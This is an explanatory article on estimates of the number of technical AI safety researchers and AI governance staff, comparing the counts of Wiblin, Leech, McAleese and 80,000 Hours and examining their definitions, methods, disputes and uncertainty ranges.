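# How many people work on AI safety: counts of technical researchers and governance staff

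## What a headcount of AI safety workers measures

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, which in most of the counts discussed here means harm on the scale of human extinction. Nobody keeps an official register of the people who work in it. There are only a handful of estimates by individuals, most of them posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular in the field, or published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Readers are most likely to have seen Stephen McAleese's estimates of about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in 2025. By those estimates, the technical group went from three times the size of the non-technical group to only slightly larger. How much of that change came from hiring depends on whom he counted each time and how he defined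 "technical" and "non-technical".

### Who counts

The unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), so two people working half time count as one FTE. This matters because the field has many part-timers and hobbyists. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020) found 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical posts, but knew of only 37 who did the work full time.

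Technical AI safety research is machine learning, theoretical or conceptual research meant to make AI systems safe. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can and will do). For example, a research engineer might trace which internal parts of a language model produce a false answer. AI governance work is research, policy-making and advocacy on how companies, governments and international bodies should handle risks from AI, such as drafting incident-reporting rules for AI developers. McAleese's category of non-technical AI safety work is broader than governance. It also includes forecasting, grantmaking and whistleblower support, so it covers a foundation's grant officer who does no governance work. Treating his non-technical total as a count of governance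 staff therefore overstates their number.

Some jobs can be counted as either technical or governance work. A person who runs model evaluations at a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute does machine learning engineering day to day, but works for a government and produces results that inform policy. This person counts as technical if jobs are sorted by task, but as governance staff if they are sorted by employer. McAleese's 2025 lists include the institute in both categories. An institute of this kind can employ dozens of evaluators, so the choice of sorting method is enough to change the ratio of technical to governance staff.

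The count also depends on what "safety" means. Nguyen and Barnett, in *PSA*, argue that most of the AI safety community does not work on alignment in the strict sense of making superintelligent systems follow human values or instructions. They estimate that those who do are roughly one research centre, probably one newly announced group, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. They class capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy and control (methods for using a model safely even if it is untrustworthy) as mostly indirect work. Under their definition, a count of alignment researchers would be a small fraction of the usual technical total.

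Few people who count AI safety workers write down their rules, but Hilton (2023) did in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. He left out people who were still training for a safety career, and engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use but that mainly serve another purpose. He counted only time spent on potentially existential risks, which excludes much of AI ethics. In a comment on 80,000 Hours' problem profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), he said that he would not count the hours he had spent writing the profile, and that he found operations staff at a safety organisation hard to classify.

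A headcount depends heavily on whether it includes operations staff. Wiblin (2017) estimated in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* that around half of the staff at a research organisation do something other than research. If that holds, counting everyone on the payroll gives about twice the total of counting only researchers.

One reader objected to Hilton's drawing the line at all, arguing that singling out people who work "directly" on existential risk discounts researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from theirs, and creates an us-against-them attitude in a field that should want allies. This is partly a complaint about tone, but the first point is a real measurement problem. Two people can run the same experiment on model robustness, and a headcount will include only one of them because of where they work or what they say the experiment is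 for.

### Why anyone counts

People usually count AI safety workers to judge how neglected the problem is, meaning how few people or resources are devoted to it. 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, and uses the ranking to advise people on careers. It includes neglectedness on the theory that the first people to work on a problem make the easiest and most useful discoveries, so an extra worker does more good where few have worked before.

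Wiblin guessed in 2017 that doubling the effort on AI safety would reduce the risk by around 1%. Suppose each further doubling has the same effect. A field of 100 people would then need 100 recruits to achieve that reduction, and a field of 1,000 would need 1,000, so the average recruit to the larger field would reduce the risk by a tenth as much. The assumption of equal returns to each doubling is crude, and it could be wrong in either direction for a problem that needs a critical mass of people, but most appeals to these headcounts rely on something like it.

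Some writers use headcounts to argue that more people should join the field. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post about recruiting mid-career professionals, compares a field of 1,100 to a few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organisation. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, June 2022) used a low technical headcount to urge young people in effective altruism (EA, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources) to try technical work. In May 2023 tlevin withdrew the advice and recommended governance for most of them, because governance had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so, not because of a new headcount.

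A rough number is enough to judge whether AI safety is neglected, even if it is off by a third. Hilton spent about two days on his estimate and thought more work would be pointless, because fields of 300 and 400 people are both tiny and would lead to the same career advice. That is reasonable, but it means the people who made these estimates did not design them to answer finer questions, such as how fast the technical and governance sides are growing or which is larger. If the two sides are close in size, an error of a third could change which one appears larger.

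### Three ways of counting

An organisation-list count adds up estimates of the relevant staff at each institute, company and university group on a list. It works well for a ten-person non-profit with a staff page and less well for a safety team inside a large company, and it misses people whose employer is not on the list.

A database count starts with a list of named people, usually from AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety that Issa Rice started building in October 2017. Whoever does the count then has to judge which of those people still work in the field and how much of their time they spend on it.

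An academic-share count multiplies the number of university AI researchers by the fraction whose work is relevant to safety. Leech used this method to include people who contribute to AI safety without calling their work that.

The choice of method matters. Hilton tried all three, and his average figures for technical researchers differed by a factor of about three.

Rice says that his database, AI Watch, has no firm criteria for inclusion, though it looks the most solid of these sources because it lists names. He looks for public output on AI safety, such as a paper, a blog post or a substantial comment. Where an organisation deals with global catastrophes in general and he cannot tell which staff work on AI, he adds everyone, and he does the same at companies trying to build human-level AI. He also adds office managers. Many entries lack start and end dates, so people who have left are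 hard to remove. All of this raises the raw count, but omissions lower it. Rice says the people most often missing are individual researchers, former staff and interns, and he deliberately excludes funders, which removes part of what McAleese would call non-technical work. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* based its 2022 estimate on this database after adjusting the count for each organisation by judgement, with a warning about double counting and departed staff.

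Leech's method has the advantage that one can see exactly where the guesswork enters. He started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then multiplied by a relevance share:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities (what systems can do), and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. SL appears in both terms, so the result is directly proportional to it. With invented values of 90% for C, 2% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the result is 0.65%, or roughly 550 to 670 people. If SL is 1% instead, the result is 55 to 67 people. Leech said none of the parameters was obvious and told readers to substitute their own. He also treated a unit of academic work as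 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI.

Some of Leech's readers thought even that discount was too small. One, posting as Buck, argued that alignment needs focused attention, that people with other goals will seldom help with its core problems, and that effective altruist groups did about 70% of the work by value. Another pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well staffed just because universities are full of people who study animals. This comparison is a good one and explains why most later counters have kept to lists of organisations that explicitly work on AI safety, but it does not refute Leech, who wanted to know whether useful work was going uncounted.

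### Figures from before September 2022

The oldest widely quoted number is Wiblin's 2017 figure of fewer than 100 people worldwide working on how to make AI safe. His profile combines technical and strategic research without giving separate numbers. A few staff counts from the same period suggest that there were few technical researchers. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar, lists seven research fellows at the end of 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then the largest technical group. It lists three or four FTEs at Google DeepMind, most of them new arrivals, and perhaps about one each at OpenAI and Google Brain.

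The news site Vox gave a figure of about 50 full-time technical researchers in an article whose web address is dated 21 December 2018, and tlevin also dates the figure to 2018. Later lists date it to 2020, possibly because an EA Handbook post, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, linked to the article in November 2020. In 2022 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote on Twitter that the field had about ten groups of about ten researchers, so 100 in all, up from about 30 in 2017. He later said that he had made the estimate off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth.

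Two forum posts from 2022 gave somewhat higher figures for technical researchers, one of about 150 and the other, by tlevin, of 100 to 200. Tlevin's figure was widely repeated but was based on little evidence. A footnote in the post lists four inputs, none of them a new count of researchers. Two were earlier estimates, the 2017 figure of fewer than 100 and the Vox figure of 50. The third was a survey of effective altruists in which 430 said they worked on AI, governance people included. The fourth was a report that a technical course had close to 100 facilitators, most of whom did not do technical research.

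Leech objected that 100 to 200 was a serious undercount, since his own incomplete tally from two years earlier had reached 300. That tally included 40 people at MIRI, whose research page listed nine, and 34 in AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where tlevin could find only a safety research group of four. Leech explained that he had heard MIRI was larger than its page suggested, and that he had counted a scholars' programme at Oxford because he expected it to grow, which it did not. Pressed for a current number, he guessed 600 people working seriously on at least one alignment project, or 350 FTEs, and asked people not to treat the second guess as authoritative.

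| Year the figure refers to | Figure | Who it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | fewer than 100 | anyone working on making AI safe | Wiblin |
| 2017 | about 30 | researchers | Benjamin Todd, looking back in 2022 |
| 2018 | about 50 | full-time technical researchers | Vox |
| 2020 | 94, of whom 37 full time | authors on the Alignment Forum | Leech |
| 2020 | 778 | raw entries in AI Watch, many inactive or in other fields | Leech |
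| 2022 | about 100 | researchers | Benjamin Todd |
| 2022 | about 150 | full-time technical researchers | LessWrong post |
| 2022 | 100 to 200 | full-time technical researchers | tlevin |

The counts in the table differ mostly because each person chose to include different groups of people, and differences of that kind are not evidence about hiring. Reading the table as a time series would wrongly suggest that the field halved between 2017 and 2018.

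Almost none of these figures count governance staff separately. Wiblin's total and the survey combined them with other staff, and the Vox and forum figures left them out. The only hint of a split by headcount is that a participant in the argument over Leech's tally recalled Leech putting strategy and policy people at about half of the field. McAleese's 2022 count had three technical researchers for every governance worker, but Leech's definition and list both differ too much from McAleese's to treat the difference as a trend. No reliable ratio of technical to governance staff exists for any year before 2022.

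Farquhar reported spending on technical work and AI strategy separately. In 2014 technical work received $0.95 million and AI strategy $0.80 million. By 2016 the figures were $4.66 million and $1.50 million, a ratio of about three to one. But $1.60 million of the 2016 technical sum was industry spending, which he estimated at roughly $300,000 per researcher, far more than a non-profit paid. Without it, the ratio falls to two to one. He also left out everyone working on near-term AI policy, a group that later governance counts partly include.

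## The 2022 count by organisation

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gave separate totals for technical and non-technical work, which earlier counts had rarely attempted. Its tables, posted on 28 September 2022 and revised over the following months, add up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical full-time equivalents, which McAleese rounded to the familiar 300 and 100. Rounding adds 8% to the technical figure and 16% to the non-technical one, lowering the ratio between them from 3.2 to 1 to 3 to 1. Measuring later growth from the rounded figures therefore understates it slightly, more so for non-technical work.

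He used "researcher" for scientists, engineers and analysts, and counted only work meant to reduce existential risk. His non-technical count also included what he called meta-level work, such as the post itself.

### How he filled in the rows

McAleese ranked his sources from most to least reliable: staff pages, asking people who worked at the organisation, counting people who had written publications and forum posts, and LinkedIn's employee counts. For example, MIRI's staff page listed one leader and nine research staff, so he entered 10.

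OpenAI and DeepMind were harder to count, so McAleese counted paper authors at both. The code is public as *ai safety scraping scripts*. For DeepMind, it collects the publications that the company tagged as safety work and counts the different names on them. For OpenAI, it lists papers and their authors, and the user marks which papers are safety-related and adds any missing authors. This method can overcount or undercount, because someone who helped with a single safety paper counts as much as someone who works only on safety, and an engineer who has published nothing isn't counted. McAleese gave wide ranges for both companies, 5 to 50 for OpenAI and 5 to 60 for DeepMind.

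*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) can be used to check many of these rows. Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours describing the technical groups and noted the approximate size of most of them. The table below includes every technical row with at least 10 people in McAleese's count.

| Technical row | McAleese's estimate | His range | His confidence | Thomas and Eli |
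|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 | medium | no equivalent |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 25 | 5–50 | medium | about 20 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | medium | 20–25 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | medium | 30 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | low | about 35 technical staff |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 | high | 12–15 |
| MIRI | 10 | 5–20 | high | 11 |
| Center for AI Safety | 10 | 5–14 | high | 7–10 |
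| Fund for Alignment Research | 10 | 5–15 | high | about 9 |
| GoodAI | 10 | 5–15 | high | no figure |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 5–30 | medium | about 3 in its main technical group |
| Conjecture | 10 | 5–20 | high | about 20 |

The remaining ten rows hold 45 people, about half of them in three university labs.

The two lists agree well on small organisations. Fourteen groups have a usable figure in both, leaving out the Future of Humanity Institute, where it is unclear whom to compare. McAleese counts 155 people in these groups, and Thomas and Eli count about 195, using the midpoints of their ranges. Nearly all of this difference of about 40 comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Conjecture, since the differences for the other groups roughly cancel out. Adding those 40 people would bring the technical total to about 317 and the ratio to 3.7 to 1.

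But that correction would be rash. Thomas and Eli put a question mark beside the Anthropic figure, which is for technical staff and may include people who were not working on safety. For OpenAI, a commenter on McAleese's post later guessed that the alignment team once had only 5 to 10 people. Estimates for that one team run from 5 to 30, so outsiders' counts are clearly weakest for the companies. McAleese marked his confidence in the Conjecture figure as high, but the other list has twice his number.

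An organisation list still has the advantage of including groups that a database may miss. In November 2022 a commenter looked through AI Watch and could not find Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI, which together have 26 people in McAleese's tables. McAleese's lists also omit Ought, a group with 10 employees that Thomas and Eli describe, and he said the true figures could be higher because he had probably missed some groups.

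Benjamin Todd, who had earlier estimated about 100 researchers, commented that his latest estimate was 300 technical researchers and that this was more likely too high than too low. 80,000 Hours later used McAleese's figures in its own estimate.

### The 80 people in "Other"

The largest row in the technical table is "Other", with 80 people, or 29% of the total. These people posted on the Alignment Forum but did not work at any of the listed organisations. They were independent researchers, participants in training programmes such as SERI MATS, and master's and PhD students.

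The "Other" row replaced an earlier row for the Alignment Forum as a whole, after a complaint about double-counting. Thomas Kwa objected that most of the forum's authors were not independent, and listed the affiliations of people behind that year's top posts, such as Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI and Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind. He estimated that four or five of the eight authors he named would be counted twice. McAleese replied two days later that he had looked up every author from roughly the previous six months by hand, and that the "Other" row was the result.

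That answers the objection fairly well, but McAleese writes elsewhere in the post that about 80 people had published on the forum in the past six months. If that were the total, it could not include both 80 people with no listed employer and the DeepMind and MIRI employees Kwa had just named. The calculation that follows suggests instead that 80 people posted once, about 16 twice and about 6 three times. That makes more than 100 authors, of whom 80 could plausibly have had no listed employer.

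McAleese said he was counting full-time equivalents, but he describes no adjustment for hours in this row, so it is unclear how much of their time these people spent on safety. If the share of full-timers in Leech's 2020 tally of the same forum, 37 out of 94, held for McAleese's 80, the row would fall to about 31, the technical total to about 228 and the ratio to 2.7 to 1. Leech counted only the full-timers he knew of, so these estimates are probably too low.

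Whether to count trainees also depends on the definition. Hilton's rules for 80,000 Hours exclude people who are still preparing for a safety career, which would remove much of the "Other" row. Without the entire row, McAleese's technical total is 197 and the ratio is 2.3 to 1. A later count that lists only employers would omit these people, so comparing it with McAleese's would understate growth on the technical side.

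The organisation rows also include students. One reader thought that only about six people at CHAI did recognisable alignment research. McAleese rechecked its website and counted 40 people, of whom 21 were graduate students and 11 were interns. He lowered the row from 30 to 25, reasoning that not all of them could be working there full time. His estimate was still about four times the reader's, mostly because they differed over whether students count as researchers. At the Future of Humanity Institute he counted 12 people, of whom only two were in the AI safety research group, nine were scholars and affiliates, and one worked on governance. He kept that row at 10.

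### Why the ranges are too wide

McAleese gave each row a lower and an upper bound, which he labelled a 95% confidence interval. He added up the lower and upper bounds separately, which gave a range of 99 to 558 for technical researchers and 41 to 203 for non-technical ones.

Adding bounds in this way assumes that every error points in the same direction. For the technical total to be as low as 99, he would have to be at the bottom of his range for all 22 rows at once, having overestimated MIRI, Redwood, the students and everyone else together. If the errors were independent, some rows would be too high and others too low, and they would partly cancel. The usual approximation is then to combine the distances as squares:

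lower bound of total = total − √[(e₁ − l₁)² + (e₂ − l₂)² + … ]

Here e is the estimate for a row and l is its lower bound. The same sum with the upper bounds gives the top of the range.

| | Total | Range from adding the bounds | Range if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 277 | 99–558 | about 203–374 |
| Non-technical | 86 | 41–203 | about 70–128 |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. Some errors are shared, since a stricter definition of safety work would lower nearly every row. But it would lower both totals, so it would change the ratio less than it would change either total.

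The ratio of technical to non-technical people depends heavily on whether the errors are assumed to be independent. Taken at face value, McAleese's published ranges allow anything from 99 technical and 203 non-technical people to 558 and 41. That is a range from about two non-technical people for every technical one to nearly 14 technical people for every non-technical one. If the errors are independent, the technical group is between 1.6 and 5.3 times as large as the non-technical group. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that technical researchers were the larger group in 2022 by McAleese's definitions, but much less certain that they were three times as numerous.

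The lower bound for "Other" is 65 below its estimate. Because the formula squares each distance, this row accounts for more than three quarters of the downward uncertainty in the technical total. A better count of independent researchers and trainees would have improved the estimate more than any further work on the small non-profits.

### The dispute over the non-technical figure

The first version of the non-technical table totalled 93 people. The day after it appeared, a reader named Mauricio argued that about 55 was more accurate, mainly because McAleese had counted researchers at institutions that did not focus on AI safety. The table listed 10 people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a national security think tank, but Mauricio would have counted only a few. It listed 15 across two Cambridge institutes, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and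 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Mauricio knew of a few at most. SERI and BERI, two organisations that support work on existential risk, had no full-time non-technical researchers.

These cuts brought the total down to about 42. Mauricio then added eight people at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose AI governance team McAleese had missed, and perhaps five at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker.

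With 55 non-technical researchers and 277 technical ones, the ratio of technical to non-technical researchers is 5 to 1 instead of 3.2 to 1, a large change from one reader's objections to a handful of rows. The non-technical base would also be about a third smaller, which changes how much growth a later count would seem to show.

But Mauricio was correcting the first version of the table, which McAleese revised over the next few days. The table below compares McAleese's first and final figures with the views Mauricio gave in comments over two days.

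| Non-technical row | First figure | Mauricio's view | Final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 10 | a few | 10 |
| Leverhulme Centre | 10 | about 3 | 4 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | about 3 | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | about 2 | 4 |
| Epoch | 10 | about 3 | 4 |
| GoodAI | 10 | a few at most | moved to the technical table |
| SERI and BERI | 15 | 0 | removed |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 10 | no objection | 20 |
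| Rethink Priorities | missing | 8 | 8 |
| Open Philanthropy | missing | about 5 | 5 |
| Other | missing | about 4 | 10 |
| Three unchanged rows | 18 | no objection | 18 |
| **Total** | **93** | | **86** |

McAleese accepted most of Mauricio's points and cut 40 people, compared with the 51 Mauricio had asked for. The total changed little because he also added 33 people, including 13 that Mauricio had suggested. Another 10 came from doubling the OpenAI and DeepMind rows, after a second reader said that OpenAI had more than five non-technical researchers. The last 10 were in a new "Other" row. McAleese had found about 45 Google Scholar profiles labelled "AI governance", and about eight belonged to people he had not already counted.

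Applying Mauricio's remaining objections to the final table gives a non-technical total of about 70 and a ratio of about 4 to 1. Mauricio never disputed the increase at the two companies, which the original total of 55 left out, so 70 is a fairer figure to compare with 277.

The largest remaining disagreement was over CSET. McAleese saw a core group of about five researchers there, with 20 to 30 others, and had counted more than 20 publications that year, about half of them related to AI governance. Mauricio had heard on good authority that well under 10 of the staff focused on safety. Both could be right, since plenty of AI governance research has nothing to do with existential risk. But McAleese's own definition includes only work meant to reduce that risk, which supports Mauricio's lower figure.

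Mauricio and McAleese were partly counting different things at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Mauricio argued that the institute did more policy and field-building than research, and that its team page listed only about two researchers. McAleese replied that he had counted five people there working on AI policy and governance, but he soon lowered the row to four. The lower figure is reasonable in a count of researchers, but someone who lobbies a government for AI regulation does governance work by any ordinary definition. The 86 therefore leaves out some people who belong in a count of governance staff, and Mauricio's 55 leaves out more of them.

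The non-technical total of 86 also includes people who do not belong in a count of governance staff. Seventeen of them work at Epoch (which studies trends in AI), AI Impacts (which researches how AI might develop), Open Philanthropy and the Center on Long-Term Risk. The sorting could be arbitrary, as McAleese counted the Center on Long-Term Risk's five people as non-technical, whereas Thomas and Eli include it among the technical groups because it does foundational work in game theory. McAleese also moved GoodAI's 10 people from the non-technical count to the technical one after deciding it was more technical than not. Without that move, the totals would have been 267 technical and 96 non-technical, a ratio of 2.8 to 1.

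McAleese said in a footnote that the non-technical figure was less accurate than the technical one, because technical research is more clearly defined and he had put more work into counting it. His confidence ratings are consistent with this, as rows he marked as low confidence make up 35% of the non-technical total but only 5% of the technical total. The least certain non-technical rows are OpenAI and DeepMind, each with an estimate of 10 people and a range of 1 to 20. Anthropic has no non-technical row.

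People who worked in policy sometimes counted a much narrower group. In July 2022 a policy worker posting as Locke_USA, commenting on tlevin's post, guessed that about 25 people did applied AI policy work, meaning work designed to be useful to governments. Locke_USA was not very confident in that number but would have been highly sceptical of any list with more than 75 names, and would not have counted the non-technical researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Using the estimate of 25, there were about 11 technical researchers for every person in AI policy.

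## The 80,000 Hours estimate of 2022 and 2023

80,000 Hours estimated in December 2022 that about 400 full-time equivalents were working directly on reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. About three quarters did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. Hilton (2023) explained the method a month later in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* and gave a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. He averaged three estimates, one based on McAleese's tables. All three roughly indicate a small field, but they differ widely in how they divide it between technical and governance work.

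Hilton left out trainees, people working on risks that are not existential, and people working on other problems that might indirectly affect the risk from AI, such as preventing war between great powers, improving how institutions make decisions, or building effective altruism. He also excluded the meta-level work that McAleese counted. But his governance category is broader than McAleese's in one respect, because it includes advocates, while McAleese's tables count researchers.

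### The three inputs

| Input | Technical (90% interval) | Governance (90% interval) | Technical workers per governance worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 1.3 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 5.8 |
| McAleese, adjusted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 3.3 |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 | 2.9 |

For the first input, Hilton estimated how many full-time equivalents at each organisation in AI Watch worked directly on existential risk. He judged this from the total number of staff the database listed, the number it listed for 2022 and the number who were researchers.

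He had used the same database before. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, from August 2022, gave a total of about 300 people, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500, based on AI Watch alone. About two thirds were technical, or roughly 200 technical and 100 governance workers. Four months later, he got almost the same technical figure from the database, 196, but about 50% more governance workers, which lowered the ratio of technical to governance workers from 2:1 to 1.3:1. The database may have gained some entries in that time, but most of the change probably came from his judgement about whom to include.

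Between the two readings, a commenter named jskatt complained on McAleese's post that the database was in very bad shape. Besides the missing organisations, it lacked researchers such as John Wentworth and Mark Xu. jskatt found it strange that the 80,000 Hours profile and the official introduction to effective altruism both relied on it for their figures of about 300. Because the two figures shared a source, their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would have been.

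Adding the four missing organisations that jskatt named, at the sizes McAleese gave them, brings the AI Watch input to 212 technical and 161 governance workers. The ratio is still 1.3 to 1, so these organisations do not explain why it is low. Missing individuals may explain more of it. AI Watch's coverage is weakest for researchers without an employer, the kind of people in McAleese's "Other" row. Without that row, McAleese's technical total is 197, almost exactly the number Hilton got from the database.

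The governance figures, 151 from AI Watch and 81 from McAleese, are harder to reconcile. Some of the gap is probably because AI Watch, a database of staff, includes policy advocates whom McAleese would not have called researchers. AI Watch also adds everyone at an organisation when it is unclear who works on AI, which may have inflated its figure, although Hilton tried to correct for this.

### Counting a share of academia

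The second input is adapted from Leech's academic-share count in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. That count depends on what he called the mid-term safety hypothesis. Its weak form is that at least some work on making today's systems safe will help align human-level AI. His clearest example is transparency research. Academics have their own reasons to study how models reach their outputs, but 6 of 11 alignment proposals in a recent summary used transparency as a core mechanism. If the hypothesis is wrong and little of the work carries over, nearly all the academics drop out of the count.

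Leech kept the model conservative in other ways. He excluded well-known university safety groups such as CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute from the academic share because he had already counted them as part of the effective altruist effort. He also left out academics in non-technical fields and industry, which he estimated produced about a tenth as many AI papers as academia. Even so, he warned readers not to trust the average figures the model produced.

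As a check, Leech looked for academic work that had turned out to be useful for alignment. He found examples such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail. Buck, the critic who thought Leech's discount for academic work too small, objected that Leech had found nine such contributions over two decades, then named two from the AI safety community in a single year that he considered more important. Leech replied that he had not searched systematically and that the nine were ones he had come across. That is fair, but the relevant share still has little support from outside the model.

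To fit the method to his own rules, Hilton divided Leech's organisations into technical and governance groups, adjusted the share of computer science that counted as relevant, and added an estimate for academics in other fields. His estimate for technical work, 580, is more than twice either of the other two. It also has the widest interval, with an upper bound nearly 15 times the lower one.

Such a wide interval is unavoidable when the estimate starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academics. Each tenth of a percentage point in the relevant share adds 84 to 103 people, which is about the size of the whole governance count. If academics account for all of the difference between 580 and the other two technical figures, the share would be between 0.3% and 0.5%. Nobody can measure the share precisely enough to settle whether 0.1% or 0.4% is more plausible, and that choice would change the technical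 input by some 300 people.

### The adjusted McAleese figures

For the third input, Hilton says only that he made minor changes to how McAleese had categorised organisations. One change was presumably to move the Center on Long-Term Risk to the technical side, where Thomas and Eli had also put it. McAleese's non-technical total is 86 (range 41 to 203) and Hilton's governance figure is 81 (range 36 to 193). The differences of 5, 5 and 10 are exactly the estimate, lower bound and upper bound that McAleese gave for the Center. The technical figures don't match as neatly, partly because McAleese kept adding groups to his technical table until February 2023.

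Hilton's technical figure of 267 is so close to McAleese's that it must still include most of the "Other" row, which seems to conflict with his rule against counting people in training. Without the row's 80 people, the third input would be 187 and the technical average would fall from 312 to 277. The overall total would be 384, which still rounds to 400.

### How the average works

Hilton combined the three inputs with a geometric mean. To find the geometric mean of three numbers, one multiplies them together and takes the cube root:

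technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

governance: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The total is 419, and the technical share is 74%, which matches the published 400 and three quarters.

A geometric mean suits estimates that differ by multiples. If one person guesses 100 and another guesses 400, the ordinary average is 250, which is two and a half times the low guess but more than half the high one. The geometric mean is 200, which is twice the low guess and half the high one, so errors by a factor of two count equally in either direction. Headcounts built by multiplying uncertain quantities tend to be wrong by a multiple. An ordinary average of Hilton's inputs gives 348 technical and 111 governance workers, or 458 in total before rounding, because the single high estimate of 580 has more influence.

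To combine the intervals, Hilton assumed that each estimate was roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The width of the combined interval then depends on whether the three estimates share their errors. The 90% interval for the total would be roughly 260 to 700 if the errors were independent, and about 150 to 1,100 if the estimates were all too high or all too low together. The published interval of 200 to 1,000 is closer to the second range, which is appropriate because the same person made the judgement calls for all three estimates and many of the same organisations appear in each.

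### What the average hides

The published split of three to one is an average of 1.3, 5.8 and 3.3 to one. It does little to confirm McAleese's ratio, because the 3.3 comes from his own count with small changes, and the other two figures are far from his ratio, one below it and one above. The average depends heavily on the choice of sources, as leaving out one input at a time shows.

| Inputs averaged | Technical | Governance | Total | Ratio |
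|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 312 | 107 | 419 | 2.9 |
| Without AI Watch | 394 | 90 | 484 | 4.4 |
| Without Leech | 229 | 111 | 340 | 2.1 |
| Without McAleese | 337 | 123 | 460 | 2.7 |

The governance figure stays between 90 and 123 whichever input is left out, but the technical figure ranges from 229 to 394. The inputs therefore differ mostly on the number of technical researchers, and in particular on how many academics to include.

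On the AI Watch figures alone, technical research and governance were already close in size in 2022. If the errors in its two intervals were lognormal and independent, there was about a one-in-three chance that governance was already larger. Errors that affected both sides alike would make that less likely, and the other two inputs make it very unlikely. If a later count finds equal numbers on each side, governance will seem to have grown much faster than technical research when measured from the average, but only modestly faster when measured from AI Watch.

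In August 2022 the profile estimated that there were 300 people, about 200 in technical work and 100 in governance. On 19 December it raised the total to 400, with about 300 in technical work and still about 100 in governance. Hilton warned that the number of researchers had not changed notably and that he hoped the new figure was a better estimate.

The table above suggests that the extra 100 people, and the shift towards technical work, came entirely from the decision to include a share of academics. Without the Leech input, the average is 340 people, 67% of them technical. Rounded to the nearest hundred, that matches the August estimate. Whether including academics improved the estimate depends on the mid-term safety hypothesis, on which researchers disagreed.

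### People in complementary roles

Hilton separately estimated that about 770 people were in complementary roles, which support the work without doing it directly. 80,000 Hours rounded this to 800. The August profile gave operations managers, journalists and people who earn money to donate it as examples, but his method could capture only the first kind. He calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff at each organisation for which AI Watch had enough data, averaged the ratios and scaled up.

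The 90% interval runs from 2 to 2,357. The lower bound is far too low for a field with 400 people working in it directly, since a single medium-sized organisation would have more than two support staff. It is so low because the ratios varied widely between organisations and Hilton assumed that the uncertainty in the ratio was normally distributed. A wide normal distribution includes very low values even when they are unrealistic.

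Another drawback of averaging the ratios is that a tiny organisation counts as much as a large one. For example, if one group has one researcher among four staff and another has 20 among 30, researchers make up 25% of the first and 67% of the second. The average is 46%, but researchers make up 62% of the combined staff. If small organisations have proportionally more support staff, this method overstates the total. Hilton's figure implies nearly two support workers for every direct one, whereas Wiblin's 2017 rule of thumb, that about half of a research organisation's staff do something other than research, implies about one.

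The 770 are in addition to the 400, for a total of nearly 1,200. A later count that included all employees could therefore be almost three times Hilton's headline figure even if no one new had been hired.

### Why he stopped, and who felt left out

Hilton had spent only three or four hours on the August estimate, compared with two days on the new one. He thought the career advice would be the same whether the number was 300 or 400. He also doubted that more time would help much, because the errors in the underlying data were large and hard to fix, and a longer study would still have relied on his judgement about what counts as direct work.

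A reader named Sanjay pointed out that someone reading the profile could not tell whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese answered in October 2025 that a few thousand full-time equivalents seemed like the minimum, judging by the resources similar problems had needed. By that standard, Hilton was right that the difference between 300 and 400 hardly mattered for career advice.

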